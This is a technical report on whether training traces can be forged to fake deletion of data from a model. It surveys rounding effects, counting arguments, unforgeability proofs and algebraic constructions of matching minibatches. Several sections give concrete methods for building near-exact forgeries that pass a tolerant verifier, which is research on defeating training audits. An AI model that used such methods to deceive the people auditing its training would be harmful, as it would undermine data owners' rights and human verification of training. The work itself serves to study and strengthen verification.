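If the developer records the seed that generated the random choices, the verifier can repeat them and the calculation becomes deterministic again. Small updates no longer vanish automatically, but coarse spacing still helps the forger because two slightly different updates give the same weight unless the random cutoff falls between them. The probability that it does is the difference between the updates divided by the spacing. Without the seed, even an honest rerun fails to reproduce the weights. If every weight in LeNet-5 were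 near 0.1 and received an update of 10⁻⁵, two honest runs would disagree on about 2,500 weights and end up about 0.02 apart.

### Training in 8 bits and 4 bits

Nobody appears to have tested forging in 8-bit or 4-bit training. Suliman and colleagues tested it in float32 and in mixed precision with float16 and bfloat16. Nazemi and colleagues expect rounding to erase more updates in coarser formats, as do Miahi and Belilovsky. Other work on these formats gives some idea of what a forger would face.

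In *Predicting Lost Updates Is Not Enough to Choose a Rounding Policy*, Shang (2026) continued training Pythia-410M, a small language model. In some runs, Shang rounded 405 million of its weights to the E4M3 grid after every update, without keeping a higher-precision copy. When Shang retained Adam's averages from earlier training, about 99.7 percent of these weights stayed the same at each update. More than a million still changed, and a forger would have to change the same ones in the same directions. Shang kept the remaining parameters and Adam's averages in float32, where rounding erases very few changes.

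A developer might choose to train this way because, in Shang's runs, ordinary rounding gave a lower validation loss after 256 updates than stochastic rounding or float32 weights. The advantage may be specific to short runs that continue training an existing model, since stochastic rounding did better in Shang's earlier experiments, which trained models from scratch.

Coarser formats can also make a weight more sensitive to the minibatch. If a developer starts from a bfloat16 model and switches to E4M3, some weights lie exactly halfway between two 8-bit values, and even the smallest update can determine which value they round to. *Draw Once* (2026) reports this for about 6.2 percent of the matrix weights in each of nine models. At the first step, the 8-bit copy of such a weight depends on the direction of its update, so a forger would have to get hundreds of millions of directions right in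 a model with 8 billion weights.

*CertiSum* (2026) presents a way to get bitwise-identical training results in 4-bit formats on different hardware. A verifier using such a system could reject any forgery that differs by even a single bit. But the system would also reproduce any match that coarse rounding had created.

### Are there enough minibatches to force a match?

A machine can store only finitely many gradients, and there are only finitely many possible minibatches. If there are more possible minibatches than storable gradients, some minibatches must share a gradient. The counts below are this report's own calculations, not published results. They assume the machine always adds the examples' gradients in a fixed order, so that each minibatch has exactly one stored gradient.

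A float32 gradient for LeNet-5 has 61,706 entries of 32 bits each, or 1,974,592 bits in total, so there are at most 2^1,974,592 possible gradients.

MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the number of possible minibatches of 100 images is about 60,000^100/100!, or about 2^1,587/2^525 = 2^1,062. There are so many more possible gradients than minibatches that an accidental match would be very surprising.

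That comparison exaggerates the odds against a match, because real gradients cluster in a small part of the possible range. But even if each weight independently had a 50 percent chance of matching its recorded value, the expected number of matching minibatches would be 2^1,062 × 2^−61,706, or practically zero. The forger could expect one match only if each weight's chance were at least about 98.8 percent.

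The result changes if the forger may invent images. An image of 28 by 28 pixels with one of ten labels has 256^784 × 10 possible forms, or about 2^6,275.3. The order of images in a minibatch does not matter, so dividing by 1,000! gives about 2^6,266,793 possible minibatches of 1,000 images. There are at most 2^1,974,592 possible gradients, so at most that many minibatches can have a gradient that no other minibatch produces. They make up at most a fraction 2^−4,292,201 of the total, so nearly every valid minibatch of this size shares its exact gradient with another. The argument needs at least 316 images per minibatch.

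| Model and minibatch | Possible gradients in float32 | Possible minibatches | Must some share a gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 100 MNIST images | 2^1,974,592 | 2^1,062 | No |
| LeNet-5, 100 valid images | 2^1,974,592 | 2^627,007 | No |
| LeNet-5, 1,000 valid images | 2^1,974,592 | 2^6,266,793 | Yes |
| 8-billion-weight language model, 4 million tokens | 2^256,000,000,000 | 2^68,000,000 | No |

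Even in the third row, the argument does not guarantee a partner for any minibatch that a developer actually used. "Nearly every minibatch" refers to all possible minibatches, and almost all of these consist of images that look like television static. The argument allows 2^1,974,592 exceptions, and there are only about 2^7,331 ways to choose 1,000 real MNIST images, so the real minibatches could all be exceptions. Even if a partner exists, it could contain the image that the owner needs to delete.

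The language model in the last row has a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) tokens, which are short pieces of text. Each token therefore supplies 17 bits of choice, and a batch of 4 million tokens supplies 68 million bits. The gradient has 8 billion entries of 32 bits each, or 256 billion bits, so a batch would need about 15 billion tokens before counting could guarantee a match. Storing each entry in 4 bits would still leave 32 billion bits, far more than the batch supplies. Counting does not rule out matches for language models, but it gives no reason to expect them.

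Vanishing updates can reduce the number of possible outcomes much further. Suppose a model has coarse weights and no master copy, and a step moves only a few weights, each to a neighboring storable value. The outcome depends only on which weights moved and in which direction. In LeNet-5, moving 90 weights gives about 2^1,063 possible outcomes, roughly the number of MNIST minibatches of 100. If a step moved fewer weights than that, and all outcomes were equally likely, an accidental match among real images would become plausible. In the language model, the corresponding threshold is around 5 million moved weights, or 0.065 percent of the total. The steps that Shang measured moved about 0.3 percent of the 8-bit weights, so updates would have to be sparser than those for an accidental match to become plausible in this model.

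### A match may exist without being findable

Even if a matching minibatch exists, a forger still has to find it. For minibatches of 1,000 invented images, random guessing would take around 2^1,974,592 attempts if the gradients were evenly distributed. A computer trying a billion billion minibatches per second since the Big Bang would have made about 2^118 attempts, enough to match fewer than four float32 weights.

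Suliman and colleagues tried exhaustive search on very small problems, with three classes and four-pixel images that had two to six brightness levels. For each setting, they computed the gradient of one minibatch and compared it with the gradients of all the others. They found no match in any search they completed, the largest of which covered about 7.6 million minibatches. This is weak evidence about larger problems. Even the simpler of their two models, a logistic regression, has at least 12 weights, so its gradient has at least 384 bits in float32, while 7.6 million is only about 2^23. Unless the gradients were heavily clustered, a match by chance would have been extremely unlikely.

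Instead of guessing at random, a forger can try to solve for the images directly, because gradients follow known formulas. Like gradients, cryptographic hash functions assign many inputs to the same output, but hash functions are designed to have no pattern that would help someone find two such inputs, and gradients are not. The forger's difficulty is that the solutions must lie in the valid domain. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding such solutions may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression, but they have no proof.

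## Can a training step be proved unforgeable within its own dataset?

Algebra can sometimes prove that a dataset contains no match, even when the dataset is too large to search exhaustively. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* was the first attempt to prove forgery impossible, according to the abstract on the *Publications* page of Baluta's website. The paper gives conditions that a computer can test efficiently on a single checkpoint. If the checkpoint meets them, no other set of examples from the dataset can produce the same update at that step. Every checkpoint the team sampled met the conditions, including some that earlier methods had classed as forgeable.

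The motive was partly legal. In a talk on the paper, Baluta asked whether an algorithm could settle artists' lawsuits against AI companies "beyond reasonable doubt". Suppose a developer's trace lists a minibatch that doesn't include a disputed picture, and recomputing the step gives exactly the recorded update. If no other selection from a pool that includes the picture gives that update, then a developer who had only that pool did not use the picture in that step. The verifier has to put the picture in the pool, because the proof doesn't cover examples outside it.

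### Independent gradients

A little linear algebra illustrates how such a proof can work. At a given checkpoint, each example i has a gradient gᵢ, a list of p numbers for a network with p weights. Write the gradients of all N examples side by side as the columns of a matrix G. Describe a minibatch by a list z of N zeros and ones, with a 1 for each example it contains. The minibatch's total gradient is then Gz, and two minibatches of the same size have the same average gradient exactly when

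G(z − z′) = 0

The columns of G are linearly independent if Gv = 0 only when every entry of v is zero. In that case z and z′ must be equal, so the two minibatches are the same. Dividing z and z′ each by the size of its minibatch extends the argument to minibatches of different sizes.

Suppose three examples have the gradients g₁ = (1, 0, 2), g₂ = (0, 1, 1) and g₃ = (1, 1, 0). If xg₁ + yg₂ + zg₃ = 0, the first two entries give x = −z and y = −z. The third gives 2x + y = −3z = 0, so x, y and z are all zero and the gradients are linearly independent. The three pairs therefore have different sums: (1, 1, 3), (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1).

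A fourth example with the gradient g₄ = (0, 0, 3) makes forgery possible, because g₁ + g₂ and g₃ + g₄ both equal (1, 1, 3). An owner who has to delete example 1 from the minibatch {1, 2} can list {3, 4} instead. But if g₄ is (0, 0, 4), no two pairs have the same sum, even though four vectors in three dimensions are always linearly dependent. Independence is therefore a stronger condition than a verifier needs, because it rules out matches between any two different weighted combinations of the gradients, while a forger can only include an example or leave it out.

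### Testing the last bit

Baluta's doctoral thesis, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), has a chapter on this work and reports results at a fixed precision of 26 bits. In fixed-point arithmetic, every number is a whole multiple of the same small step, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ if all 26 bits come after the binary point. Adding such numbers is exact unless the total is too large for the format, so the order of addition doesn't matter. The verifier can treat the gradients as lists of whole numbers and check whether two sums are equal.

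The thesis calls its test an "LSB check", after the least significant bit, the last binary digit of a number. The checkpoint passes if a matrix has full rank, which for the columns of G would mean that they are linearly independent. By a standard argument, last bits alone can establish this. If whole-number columns are dependent, then Gv = 0 for some list v of whole numbers that are not all zero. Dividing v by any common factor leaves at least one odd number in it. The columns that v multiplies by odd numbers must then add up to an even number in every row. So if every group of columns has an odd total in at least one row, the columns are independent.

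In the three-example case, the last bits of the gradients are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). All seven possible groups of these columns have an odd total in at least one row, which confirms the earlier result. Checking only the last bits can be inconclusive, however, even when the columns are independent. For example, (2, 0) and (0, 2) are independent, but all their entries are even. The advantage of this check is that it avoids rounding errors, which can make it hard to tell a very small number from zero in an ordinary rank calculation.

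For LeNet-5 and all 60,000 MNIST training images, the last bits of G would take up about 460 megabytes. Finding the rank by elimination would need at most about 2 × 10¹⁴ single-bit operations, or roughly an hour on one processor core that handles 64 bits at a time. The verifier would also have to compute a separate gradient for every image, which is about as much work as an epoch of training, and repeat all this for each checkpoint. The method scales badly with dataset size, since with a billion examples even the smallest matrix that could have independent columns would fill 125 petabytes.

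### Fifty-five checkpoints

Baluta tested 55 checkpoints: 25 of LeNet-5 on MNIST, and 25 of ResNet-mini and 5 of VGG-mini, two small image-recognition networks, on CIFAR-10. All were unforgeable at 26 bits. The test remained conclusive for LeNet-5 and ResNet-mini when the number of minibatches changed, and it could also prove LeNet-5 checkpoints unforgeable at lower precision.

A rough calculation suggests why the conditions might be easy to meet. If the last bits of G were independent, fair coin flips, a given group of columns would have an even total in all p rows with probability 2⁻ᵖ. There are fewer than 2ᴺ groups, so the probability that at least one of them does is below 2^−(p−N). LeNet-5 has 1,706 more weights than MNIST has training images, so this probability is below 2^−1,706.

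Real gradients are less random than coin flips, and some of their entries can be zero for every image. Suppose four units in LeNet-5's first fully connected layer stay switched off for the whole dataset. Each unit has 401 incoming weights, counting its bias, and 84 outgoing ones, and the gradients for all of these are zero. That leaves 59,766 nonzero rows, too few for the 60,000 columns to be linearly independent. A verifier could still test a smaller pool of images, but the proof would cover only that pool.

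Much of the randomness in the last bits presumably comes from rounding each example's gradient to the nearest representable value, so the result depends on the arithmetic as well as on the model and data. Two minibatches could have equal gradients in exact arithmetic but differ in the last bit after this rounding. They would count as different at 26 bits, though float32 training might well store the same weights for both.

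The earlier methods classed some of these checkpoints as forgeable because they accepted a small positive distance ε. Baluta frames the disagreement as a "decisional convergence query", which asks whether an approximate property still holds as the approximation reaches its limit. A random search might succeed at ε = 10⁻⁴ and at somewhat smaller values, but at a provably unforgeable checkpoint it must fail once ε is small enough.

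More searching does little to delay that failure. When Baluta doubled the number of candidate minibatches from 400 to 800, the approximate forgeries improved only marginally. High-dimensional geometry would predict this, because if the updates vary freely in d directions, the distance from the target update to the closest of M random candidates shrinks roughly as M^(−1/d). With d = 50, doubling M would reduce that distance by only about 1.4 percent.

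### More examples than weights

The gradients of individual examples cannot all be linearly independent when a dataset has more examples than the network has weights. Suliman and colleagues trained a network with 1,601 weights on Adult, a table of census records used to predict income. The usual training set has 32,561 records, but at most 1,601 of their gradients can be linearly independent.

This doesn't mean that an exact match exists. There are 2^32,561 ways to select records from the training set but 2^41,626 possible lists of 1,601 gradient entries at 26 bits each, so counting alone doesn't force any two selections to share a gradient. To forge a minibatch, the owner would need a list v containing only −1, 0 and 1 that gives Gv = 0 and removes the right record. Cryptographers study a similar task, the short integer solution problem, and rely on the difficulty of solving it for random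 matrices to build hash functions and signature schemes. The problem is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Rigorous Security Analysis for Machine Learning Systems* (Baluta, 2024), the abstract of a thesis defence, also points to a connection between the unforgeability results and lattices. But a matrix of gradients isn't random, so a verifier can't assume that forging is hard just because the cryptographic problem is.

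The same abstract describes SGD as "collision-resistant" under precise definitions. For hash functions, the term means that inputs with the same output exist but nobody can feasibly find them. In the talk on *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, it means that no two training samples give the same update at a given point in training. This is a stronger property within the pool of samples tested, because no collisions exist there, but it gives no protection against samples from outside the pool.

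### Duplicate records

A duplicate record allows the easiest exact forgery. It gives G two identical columns, so swapping one copy for the other leaves the total gradient unchanged. If the replacement takes the same position in the minibatch, the machine does the same arithmetic on the same numbers, and the stored weights match bit for bit whenever an honest rerun's would. A verifier can merge identical records before testing for independence, but the resulting proof doesn't establish which copy the developer used.

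Wang and colleagues use the broader term "gradient replica" for an example whose gradient is very similar to the deleted example's. One existing attack replaces each deleted example with its nearest neighbor of the same class, and they found it highly effective when that neighbor is a replica. Forcing the developer to choose minibatches at random doesn't help, because the replica can replace the deleted example in any minibatch. The problem is worse when several owners contribute private data, since none of them can see whether someone else has supplied the same record.

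Their remedy is to make the developer prove, without revealing the data, how close each example in the selected minibatch comes to reproducing the deleted example's update. The verifier treats very close matches as suspicious, but a close match does not prove cheating. If two hospitals hold the same patient's record and one asks for its copy to be deleted, an honest retraining will still use the other hospital's copy.

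Counting how often each record is used may be a better way to tell what the developer did. Developers often use every record once per epoch. A developer who replaces a deleted record with its duplicate then has to list the duplicate twice, and a verifier can notice the repeat by checking the whole epoch. This doesn't work if the developer draws each minibatch from the full dataset, because repeats are then normal.

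Examples that the network predicts with very high confidence can cause the same problem as duplicates, because their gradients can round to zero. With a rounding step of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, a gradient becomes a column of zeros if all its entries are smaller in magnitude than half a step. Columns that include a zero column cannot be linearly independent, so a verifier who found one could not certify the full pool.

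### How small errors grow

Baluta and colleagues also tested whether the difference between exact and approximate forgery matters for the finished model. They found that small errors grow during training until the final models differ noticeably. Even differences of 10⁻¹⁴, caused only by adding floating-point numbers in a different order, made training diverge over five epochs.

Growth on this scale doesn't require any one step to be very unstable. Five epochs on MNIST with 100 images per minibatch take 3,000 updates. If the distance between two runs grew by 0.92 percent at each update, an initial difference of 10⁻¹⁴ would reach about 10⁻² by the end. This rate is illustrative, not measured, and growth in real training would vary from step to step.

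The experiment is a good reason not to call two training runs equivalent just because they agree closely at one step. It is weaker evidence that a verifier should reject every small error, since the errors of 10⁻¹⁴ came from honest arithmetic. An honest developer who repeated the full training run on a machine that adds numbers in a different order would also end up with a different model. The growth of these errors does not expose a forged trace under the usual step-by-step check, because the verifier reloads the recorded checkpoint before each step. It would help a verifier who replayed many steps without reloading a checkpoint, but only if honest replays were bit-exact.

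### What the proof leaves open

Suliman and colleagues do not dispute that the traces in earlier experiments are unforgeable by selection from the existing dataset, but they object to the assumption that the verifier accepts no error. By their account, Baluta and colleagues reason that anyone with the original random seeds, software and hardware can repeat the calculation exactly, so any discrepancy must indicate foul play. Suliman and colleagues got zero error under those conditions, but they consider it unrealistic to always require this, particularly when the original hardware is unavailable.

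Once the verifier accepts any error, independence gives very little protection. It only guarantees that two different minibatches have different total gradients, and at 26 bits the difference could be a single step of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ in one entry. With 100 examples per minibatch and a learning rate of 0.01, the two updates would then differ in one weight by about 1.5 × 10⁻¹², far less than honest reruns of LeNet usually differ. If the weight were near 0.1, a float32 machine would store the same value for both minibatches more than 99.9 percent of the time. No one has found a forgery this close among real examples, and the distances in published attacks suggest that none is easy to find, but independence doesn't rule one out.

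The other objection is that a forger who can invent images can add columns to G that the verifier never tested. There are far more valid images than LeNet-5 has weights, so the gradients of all valid examples cannot be linearly independent.

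## Can an exact match be constructed from new data?

A forger who may invent training images can treat their pixels as unknowns in a set of equations and try to solve for values that produce the recorded gradient. Suliman and colleagues analyzed these equations for fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. They concluded that no two single examples have the same gradient, but that larger minibatches can match if pixels may take any real value. It is much less clear whether minibatches of valid images can match.

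### One example at a time

Let x be an input with d numbers, such as the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The first layer has d₁ hidden units. Each unit adds a bias to a weighted sum of the inputs and passes the total through an activation function. Let δ₁ be the list of d₁ rates at which the loss changes with each unit's total.

Raising a unit's bias raises its total by the same amount, so the gradient for the biases is δ₁ itself. Raising a weight raises the total by that amount times the input. The gradient for the weight table W₁, which has d rows and d₁ columns, is therefore an outer product:

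∇W₁ = x δ₁ᵀ

The first layer's weight gradient is xδ₁ᵀ, where x is the input and δ₁ is the layer's bias gradient. Its entry in row i and column j is input i times entry j of δ₁. If a second example x′ gives the same bias and weight gradients, then (x′ − x)δ₁ᵀ = 0, so x′ = x unless every entry of δ₁ is zero. For example, if x = (2, 3) and a unit's bias gradient is 0.5, its weight gradient is (1, 1.5), and dividing that by 0.5 gives back (2, 3).

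A similar argument shows that the labels must match. In the last layer, δ is the list of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. It is never zero in real arithmetic, because softmax probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Two examples with the same last-layer gradients must therefore have the same inputs to that layer, and so the same predictions. Subtracting δ from the predictions then gives the same label.

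Attackers use the same division to recover private data in federated learning, where participants train a shared model by sending gradients instead of their data. *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2024) explains the division for a single example, and *No More Guessing* (2026) specifies that the bias gradient must be nonzero. This condition is also necessary for the proof by Suliman and colleagues, which does not state it.

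The condition can fail with the common ReLU activation, which outputs zero when a unit's total is negative. *SRATTA* (2023) shows that a unit that outputs zero has zero gradient for its weights and bias. If two images with the same label both switch off every unit in the first layer, they have the same gradient, and swapping them can give a bit-exact match. If each unit were off for a random half of the images, about one image in 256 would switch off a whole layer of 8 units, and practically none would switch off a layer of 100.

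The biases also matter. In a two-class model without them, an image with a score of 1 in favor of its correct class has the same gradient as a copy about 1.597 times as bright.

The result for single examples also limits forgery with larger minibatches. If the forger replaces one example and keeps the rest, the shared examples contribute equally to both average gradients, so the replacement must have the same gradient as the deleted example. Apart from these exceptions, that means it is the same example. To delete one example with an algebraically exact match, the forger therefore has to change at least one other example.

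### Changing several images together

For a minibatch, put the b inputs side by side as the columns of a table X, and stack their δ₁ lists as the rows of a table D₁. Then b∇W₁ = XD₁. Suliman and colleagues keep the labels and add a table of changes, P, to the images. They look for a nonzero P that meets two conditions:

W₁ᵀP = 0 and PD₁ = 0

If W₁ᵀP = 0, the changes cancel out in every hidden unit's total, so the predictions and the activations in every layer stay the same. The δ lists also stay the same because the labels are unchanged. The gradients for all the biases and for the weights in later layers depend only on activations and δ lists, so they are preserved. The first layer's weight gradient also depends directly on the images. It becomes (X + P)D₁ = XD₁ + PD₁, which equals XD₁ if PD₁ = 0.

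A network with two inputs and one hidden unit gives a small example. The unit's weights are (1, 1), the images are (5, 3) and (4, 6), and their δ values are 0.2 and −0.4. The forger replaces the images with (7, 1) and (5, 5). The unit's totals are still 8 and 10, before its bias, and the summed weight gradient is also unchanged:

0.2 × (5, 3) − 0.4 × (4, 6) = (−0.6, −1.8)

0.2 × (7, 1) − 0.4 × (5, 5) = (−0.6, −1.8)

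### How large the minibatch must be

P has db unknown entries. PD₁ = 0 gives dd₁ equations and W₁ᵀP = 0 gives bd₁, so there are more unknowns than equations if

db > d₁(d + b)

A nonzero solution P must then exist, and any multiple of P is also a solution, so there are infinitely many. For 32 MNIST images and 8 hidden units, there are 25,088 unknowns and 6,528 equations. With 100 hidden units, the same unknowns must satisfy 81,600 equations, so comparing the two counts no longer guarantees a nonzero solution.

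Suliman (2026), in *A Study of Privacy Preservation in Machine Learning Systems*, calls this a "worst case condition" because some equations may repeat information in others. Some equations always do. A simpler construction works whenever d₁ is smaller than both d and b. Let v be a nonzero list of d numbers with W₁ᵀv = 0, and let u be a nonzero list of b numbers with uᵀD₁ = 0. Such lists exist because each has more entries than the d₁ equations it must satisfy. Then P = vuᵀ meets both conditions. Combining such solutions gives at least (d − d₁)(b − d₁) independent choices of P.

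| Hidden units | MNIST images | Unknowns | Equations | Independent solutions guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 25,088 | 6,528 | 18,624 |
| 31 | 32 | 25,088 | 25,296 | 753 |
| 100 | 32 | 25,088 | 81,600 | None |
| 100 | 101 | 79,184 | 88,500 | 684 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 784,000 | 178,400 | 615,600 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 784,000 | 1,784,000 | None |

If W₁ or D₁ does not have full rank, solutions may exist even where the table does not guarantee any. This method covers only minibatches that leave the hidden units' totals unchanged, but a forger could also look for minibatches that change them.

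Research on gradient inversion limits that wider search when the minibatch is small. *SPEAR* (2024) uses the fact that a first-layer gradient is a product of two matrices, one of which contains the inputs. This product has many factorizations, all related by invertible b-by-b matrices, where b is the minibatch size. According to *SPEAR++* (2025), this relation requires full-rank matrices and a minibatch no larger than the layer's input or output dimension. Under these conditions, every image in an exact forgery of the same size is therefore a weighted sum of the original images. Few such sums of real photographs are valid images, because averages usually have fractional pixel values, and combinations such as x₁ + x₂ − x₃ have whole values but often leave the range from 0 to 255.

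### New labels in a one-layer network

If the network has only one layer, it is multi-class logistic regression, and the forger can change the labels too. The model's summed gradient is XD, where each row of D is one example's predicted probabilities minus its label. Each row of D sums to zero because the probabilities and the label each sum to 1.

Suliman and colleagues reverse the usual order of calculation. They choose a new table D′ whose rows add up to zero, solve X′D′ = XD for the images X′, run the model on those images, and subtract D′ from the predictions to get the labels. They prove that infinitely many such minibatches exist if the batch size b is greater than the rank of the gradient. That rank is at most n − 1 for n classes, so ten examples are enough for MNIST's ten classes.

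Their recipe requires only that the rank of D′ be at least that of the gradient, but each row of the gradient must also be a linear combination of the rows of D′. For example, if every row of the gradient is a multiple of (1, −1, 0) and every row of D′ is a multiple of (0, 1, −1), both have rank 1 but no X′ works. A D′ of rank n − 1 avoids the problem because its rows span all vectors whose entries sum to zero.

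The resulting labels are rarely valid. If the model predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for a new image and the chosen row of D′ is (0.4, −0.5, 0.1), the label is their difference, (0.3, 0.7, 0), which is not one-hot. Other choices give negative entries. To get a one-hot label, the forger would have to choose a row that agrees with the model's prediction for an image they have not yet calculated. The method avoids this circularity by accepting whatever label satisfies the equation.

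### From algebra to a machine

Suliman and colleagues tested the perturbation method on 32 MNIST images and a two-layer ReLU network with 8 hidden units. The forging error was about 10⁻⁷. Their method for one-layer networks gave errors of the same order on MNIST and CIFAR-10, about five orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier attacks.

Even these constructions, which are exact in algebra, do not match bit for bit, because the computer rounds when it solves the equations, stores the new images and calculates their gradients. A verifier with a tolerance of zero would reject them, while one who allowed for ordinary rounding errors would probably accept them if nobody checked the pixels and labels.

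Rounding the new pixels to whole values would make the match much worse. Suppose the 32 images have δ values of about 0.1 in each of the 8 hidden units. If rounding moves each pixel by a random amount of up to half a brightness level, the forging error is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ at a learning rate of 0.01, or 160 times the error Suliman and colleagues measured. This estimate ignores how the changed pixels affect the hidden units. Rounding also leaves pixels that are well outside the range from 0 to 255 out of range.

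### Why valid solutions are hard to find

The forger has infinitely many solutions for P but needs one that turns valid images into other valid images. According to Suliman and colleagues, finding one efficiently is "currently the main barrier to successful exact data forging".

Exhaustive search is hopeless. Even for their toy images with six brightness levels, there are 7.4 × 10¹⁵ possible minibatches of five.

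A computer can solve linear equations over the real numbers quickly by eliminating one unknown at a time. This doesn't work when the unknowns must be whole numbers within fixed limits, because eliminating an unknown usually produces fractions. Even one equation can be hard to solve. For example, finding a group of numbers that adds up to zero in a list of large whole numbers is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every such list would also give fast methods for many other problems that researchers believe have none.

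Several results show that related problems are hard too. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (2022) describes finding data that match a gradient as NP-complete, even for a single example. *MixCon* (2020) considers finding an input, with every entry between −1 and 1, that makes a two-layer ReLU network produce a chosen output. Under a standard assumption, no fast algorithm can find even an approximate solution in every case. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Duman Keles and Hegde, 2023) proves under a stronger assumption that deciding whether a generative model with n inputs can produce a given output exactly takes around 2ⁿ steps in the worst case.

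None of these results is about forging, and all of them concern worst cases. Although the general problem is NP-complete for a single example, it can often be solved with one division in a fully connected network with biases. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* itself avoids the difficulty by choosing the network's weights carefully. A forger also starts with one valid solution, the original minibatch, and can spread changes over many images to find another.

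The infeasibility that Suliman and colleagues propose, even for logistic regression, is therefore a conjecture. Apart from the exhaustive searches, their main experimental support comes from an earlier workshop paper, *Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think* (2024), which found that simple gradient-based optimization left high forging errors. In the conclusion of the thesis, Suliman claims "strong theoretical evidence" that stronger attacks are infeasible, which seems overstated. Suliman also acknowledges in the thesis that nobody knows whether valid solutions exist, even for simple linear models.

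### A test case: logistic regression with two classes

The existence question has an answer for two-class logistic regression, the simplest linear model. The model gives an example with score s a predicted probability of 1/(1 + e^−s), and the example's error is that probability minus its label, which is 0 or 1. The stored weights and pixels are fractions, so the scores are too.

Suppose one image has a score of 1 and the label 1, and another has a score of 2 and the label 0. Their errors are −1/(1 + e) and e²/(1 + e²). If the forger changes the same pixel by c₁ levels in one image and c₂ in the other, the condition PD = 0 becomes, after clearing the denominators,

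c₂e³ + (c₂ − c₁)e² − c₁ = 0

In 1873 Charles Hermite proved that e is not a root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients unless all the coefficients are zero, so c₁ and c₂ must both be zero. The equation has other real solutions, with c₁ about 3.275 times c₂, but none in whole numbers. The same argument works for any number of images if no two scores have the same absolute value. It rules out every other valid minibatch of the same size if, in addition, no score is zero, the model has a bias, and the images (each with an extra entry of 1 for the bias) are linearly independent.

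An algebraically exact forgery is thus usually impossible in this model, not just hard to find. But a verifier who allows for rounding doesn't require one, and a sufficiently close match is easy to construct. The forger takes 40 pixels from MNIST's empty borders that are blank in every image, and looks for a group of them whose weights add up to almost zero. The forger also looks for a group of images whose errors almost cancel, which is possible because the two classes have errors of opposite sign. The forger then brightens the chosen pixels by 200 levels in each of the chosen images. This barely changes the scores, because the weights almost cancel, or the gradient, because the errors do too.

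Forty pixels can form about 10¹² different groups, so the group sum closest to zero is likely to be within about 10⁻¹² of it. A computer can find that group by listing the million or so sums for each half of the pixels and matching the two lists. It can do the same with 40 of the images. The change in the gradient would be far smaller than ordinary float32 rounding error, and every pixel would be valid. For this model, the conjecture seems false unless it requires equality in real arithmetic.

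This forgery would probably win the game defined by Suliman and colleagues at any tolerance that accepts honest reruns, since a forged minibatch need only differ from the original in one example. It would not satisfy a deletion request, because the altered images still show the original digits. A forger can often satisfy the game's rule by changing a single pixel. With 1,000 images per minibatch, a learning rate of 0.01 and an error of 0.1 on one image, raising one of that image's pixels by one level gives a forging error of about 4 × 10⁻⁹. To be useful, the conjecture would have to require that the forged images no longer resemble the deleted one.

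Forging is harder for larger models. With ten classes, nine sums must cancel at once for the pixels, and nine more for the images. With 100 hidden units, the perturbation method needs about 100 sums of each kind to cancel. The problem then looks much more like the short integer solution problem that cryptographers rely on, so the conjecture is more plausible for larger models, though still unproven.

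### Networks outside the proofs

The proofs do not cover convolutional networks such as LeNet-5, although most forging experiments use them. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, so its gradient sums the contributions of all the patches. Even one image behaves somewhat like a minibatch of patches, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives a weighted average of patches instead of the image.

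Counting unknowns still gives a rough guide. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* notes that identifying b examples requires at least b(d + 1) gradient entries, with the label counted as one unknown. LeNet-5 has 61,706 weights, which give too few gradient entries to identify more than 78 MNIST images. Larger minibatches have more unknowns than equations, which makes real-valued forgeries plausible but does not prove that any exist.

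The proofs also do not cover transformers, the networks behind most language models. Their inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a forger cannot adjust them by small amounts. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) describes an attack called DAGER that uses this restriction and the gradients from self-attention layers to recover text, which it can do exactly under suitable assumptions. If only one text is consistent with a batch's gradient, that batch cannot be forged exactly. But recovering the true text does not always prove that no other text would produce the same gradient.

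Nobody appears to have published a proof of the conjecture for valid data, or a general construction method that would refute it. Wang and colleagues design their defenses against two approximate attacks. Citing Baluta's work, Dixit and colleagues treat exact forging as unrealistic in fixed-point arithmetic and instead measure how rare approximate matches are.

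## How rare are data points that nearly match a given gradient?

A verifier who allows for rounding accepts near matches as well as exact ones. Dixit and colleagues ask how much of the space of possible data these near matches occupy. They treat each example as a point x with d coordinates, so an image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. For fixed weights w and a target example x*, the ε-forging set contains every point whose gradient lies within ε of the target's:

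S_ε = {x : ‖∇f(w; x) − ∇f(w; x*)‖ ≤ ε}

Here f is the loss for one example, and ε limits the distance between gradients, not weights. If the set fills a billionth of the region that data can occupy, a point picked uniformly at random from that region has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching.

### Linear regression

The two-weight model in the first section was a linear regression, which predicts xᵀw. Its gradient is the error, xᵀw − y, times x, and the label y can be any real number. With weights (1, 1), the input (1, 2) and label 1 give an error of 2 and a gradient of (2, 4). The input (2, 4) with label 5 gives an error of 1 and the same gradient. In every exact match, the new input is a multiple of the old one, and the new label adjusts the error to compensate. These matches form curves, which have no volume in a space of d inputs and one label.

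For near matches, let a be the target gradient and A its length. A new input z with error s matches if ‖a − sz‖ ≤ ε. As s varies, sz moves along the line through the origin and z. That line comes no closer to a than A|sin θ|, where θ is the angle between a and z, so z must point almost exactly along a or directly away from it. Once z is fixed, s must lie in an interval of length

2√(ε² − A² sin² θ)/‖z‖

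which is at most 2ε/‖z‖. The label can vary by the same amount as s.

Suppose the inputs fill a ball of radius R and the labels run from −R to R. Adding up the label intervals over all inputs, and ignoring the restriction on direction, gives a matching fraction of at most

(d/(d − 1)) · ε/R²

If ε is much smaller than A, the restriction on direction confines z to a narrow double cone and so reduces the fraction to the order of εᵈ. For d = 784, R = 28, ε = 10⁻⁶ and A = 1, the first bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ and the second is about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰⁸.

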